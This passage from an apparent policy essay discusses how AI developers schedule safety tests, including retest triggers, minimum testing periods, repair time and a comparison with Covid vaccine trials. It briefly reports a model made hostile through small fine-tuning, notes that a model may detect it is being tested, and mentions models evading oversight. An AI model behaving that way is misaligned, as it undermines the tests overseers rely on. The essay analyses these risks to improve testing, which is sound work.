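A freeze delays the launch and keeps out late improvements, some of which may make the model safer. Developers can reduce both problems by freezing the model before its filters. Suppose the slow tests of the model alone take ten days and attacks on the whole system take four. Engineers can keep adjusting the filters for the first six days without affecting the tests of the model alone, then freeze them for the last four. If they discover an urgent safety problem during the freeze, they should fix it and restart the tests it affects.

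### Decide beforehand which changes need new tests

A developer can list early which changes to a model will trigger a new round of tests. If it waits until the model has changed to decide whether to test again, it will make that decision with a launch date in view. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. The policies differ in what triggers a new round.

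Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had the most mechanical triggers. They depended on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| Policy | Change that triggers new tests or a new assessment | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Four times the effective compute, even in the middle of a training run | Every three months |
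| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Four times the effective compute since the last full assessment | Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Deployment of a "significantly more capable" model | A report on risks every three to six months |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Anything that seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

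Outsiders can easily check a numerical threshold such as four times. Version 2 measured increases from the last full assessment, so Anthropic could not avoid testing by taking small steps. Three increases of 1.7 times each would have multiplied to almost five times, which is above the threshold. Under version 3.0, the company judges for itself whether a model is significantly more capable.

But effective compute is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile by training it on 6,000 examples, which took a tiny fraction of the compute used in its original training. A developer that relied only on the fourfold rule would not have retested the model. Compute-based triggers make sense for tests of dangerous abilities, but tests of honesty or obedience need a stricter trigger, such as any further post-training.

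The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must assess a model's serious risks before putting the model on the European market. It must also run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which can be based on time, training compute or stage of development. If the company later changes the model in a way that undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risk, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. On paper this is a strong rule, because companies have to assess the risks before they can sell the model.

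Much depends on who decides that a change is serious enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets the Code, mentions further post-training that "materially" changes a model's capabilities, and OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets that standard. Every six months it also considers whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but it sees no need to if it plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. If that newer model failed its tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, the old report would stay in place longer than intended.

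The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades human oversight.

Any list of triggers can leave out the change that matters, as happened with MCAS. A safer list ends with a default rule that the developer tests again if nobody can tell whether a change matters. Developers will then run some tests they didn't need, but they can limit the extra work by running quick automatic tests after every change, as software teams do with continuous integration, and saving the slow ones for changes on the list.

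### Give testers a minimum time

After the July break-in, OpenAI at first let outside investigators spend two days at its offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It then invited them back twice, at its own discretion, for a total of six days. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

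Transluce's agreement is closer to a guarantee because it specifies in advance that the work will last six weeks, but it doesn't delay any release. To protect a model's final tests, a minimum testing period would have to be a condition of launch, so that a developer that hands over the model five days late also launches five days late.

The rule should specify that the clock starts when testers have access to a working model and enough capacity to run their planned tests. The clock should restart if the developer makes a change on the retest list.

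If testers get early access, a minimum testing period delays the launch less. Suppose they need 15 days. If they do all their testing after the freeze, the launch waits 15 days. If they spend 12 days on near-final checkpoints, building their tests and learning how the model behaves, and three on the frozen candidate, the launch waits only three. Three days may be enough to repeat tests that already work, but it is a short time to discover something new. OpenAI's framework treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

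A minimum testing period can also become the usual one. Once a developer has promised ten days, it has little reason to offer twenty, even for a model much harder to test. The minimum should rise with the danger level, so testers get more time with a model that may be Critical than with a small update.

### Leave room for one repair

A schedule that ends on the last day of testing works only if the model passes. The alternative is to set aside time for repairs before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

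Suppose 40% of release candidates fail their first round of final tests, and 20% of repaired ones fail again. With no time in reserve, the developer can safely meet its release date in 60% of cases. With time for one repair and one retest, this rises to 92%, because only 8% (0.4 × 0.2) fail twice. Time for a second repair would add at most eight percentage points. Planning for one round is therefore sensible unless repairs usually fail.

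The time held in reserve has to cover retesting as well as repair. It did not for GPT-5.5, and Transformer objects that the government testers who had broken the safeguards could not check the repair. Those testers already knew the weak point, so they were best placed to tell whether the repair had fixed it.

Companies do ask for repair time when their reputation is at stake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is reasonable for security flaws, which attackers could exploit if they read about them before they were fixed. But it delays the testers' report rather than the model's release, so if the model is on sale during that time, customers use it with the fault still there.

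The reserve causes no delay when a model passes the first round of testing, provided the developer can then launch early. But the developer has to give up an exact launch date. It can either announce the later date or announce nothing until the first round is over. Marketing staff will dislike both options, and a rival may launch in the meantime.

### Operation Warp Speed: risking money and keeping the trials

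Operation Warp Speed, which the US government began in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, compressed the schedule but kept the final test. Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, two of its leaders, explained the approach that August in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Companies overlapped steps they would normally have taken in sequence, preparing factories and making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

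Vaccine doses made before a trial ends are worthless if the vaccine fails. Suppose early production costs $1 billion, saves four months and has a 50% chance of being useful. The expected waste is $500 million, and the expected time saved is two months. Starting early is worthwhile if having the vaccine a month sooner is worth more than $250 million. In a pandemic that had closed much of the economy, a month was worth far more than that.

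The final trials remained large, with about 44,000 volunteers in Pfizer's and about 30,000 in Moderna's. In October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, published guidance on the evidence it wanted for emergency authorisation, including safety data covering a median of at least two months after the last dose. The guidance made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and the *New York Times* reported that White House officials had tried to block it. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the safety data. The FDA authorised its vaccine on 11 December.

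Some of the programme's investments also failed. The government agreed to pay up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine from Sanofi and GSK that never received American authorisation. A factory in Baltimore ruined up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by contaminating it with ingredients of another vaccine, but quality checks caught the problem before anyone received any of those doses. AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for more than six weeks while investigators looked into a volunteer's illness. The regulator could still reject a vaccine after the government had spent money on it.

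Emergency authorisation required less follow-up than full approval, and even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 22,000 people has about an 80% chance of recording no cases. In April 2021, American authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days because a rare clotting disorder had emerged in wider use.

AI developers can copy part of this. They can pay for chips, build safeguards, write new tests and prepare a launch before they have results, and if the model then fails, they lose money. Doses in a warehouse harm nobody while a trial runs, but developers can't train or test a model without running it. Internal deployment is therefore closer to giving people doses than to making them early, except that the volunteers in the vaccine trials had agreed to take a risk and Hugging Face had not.

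The vaccine trials also had advantages that AI testers lack. Manufacturers did not alter the vaccine during the trials. Researchers could count infections in two groups, and in Pfizer's final analysis 162 of the 170 cases were among people who had received the placebo. AI testers have no agreed measure that is equally clear, and a model, unlike a vaccine, may detect that it is being tested. The largest difference is that the FDA did not make or sell the vaccines, whereas an AI company that applied all four scheduling rules would still be deciding whether its own product had passed.

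### Do fixed gates lead to delay and box-ticking?

A fixed gate can delay a harmless update as long as a dangerous one. It can also encourage staff to produce the required document on time regardless of its quality. Anthropic ran into this problem with its three-month interval and moved to six months in 2024, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

Staff can also shape the evidence to fit the gate, for example by choosing easy scenarios when the rule is "no failures in 100 scenarios". If the gate becomes too burdensome, the company can change the rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

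The objection about delay is partly right, especially for gates that depend on dates. A gate that depends on evidence can open early. A small update that triggers nothing on the retest list and passes the automatic tests can go out the same day. The developer can then reserve the slow checks for new abilities, new tools and models close to a danger threshold. Some delay will remain, because stopping a model also delays its release.

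It is harder to address the problem of companies not keeping their commitments. Making promises vaguer doesn't help if a company abandons flexible promises as easily as fixed ones, and outsiders can more easily notice when it breaks a precise rule. Everyone could see that Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause because the earlier version was public. Similarly, Apollo and Transluce have negotiated rights to report what OpenAI withheld. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to pretend it has cooperated, though they can't force it to cooperate.

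One company can't solve the problem of competition alone. OpenAI paused some of its training on its own in August, but it has since argued that a developer that holds back alone may lose ground to others. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that all developers be required to show that adequate safeguards are in place before their models pass agreed thresholds, beginning with a check of how well people can monitor the model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

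If every developer had to wait at the same gate, a careful developer would lose less by waiting. But the proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. The F-35's probation failed as a gate because it lacked such a definition.
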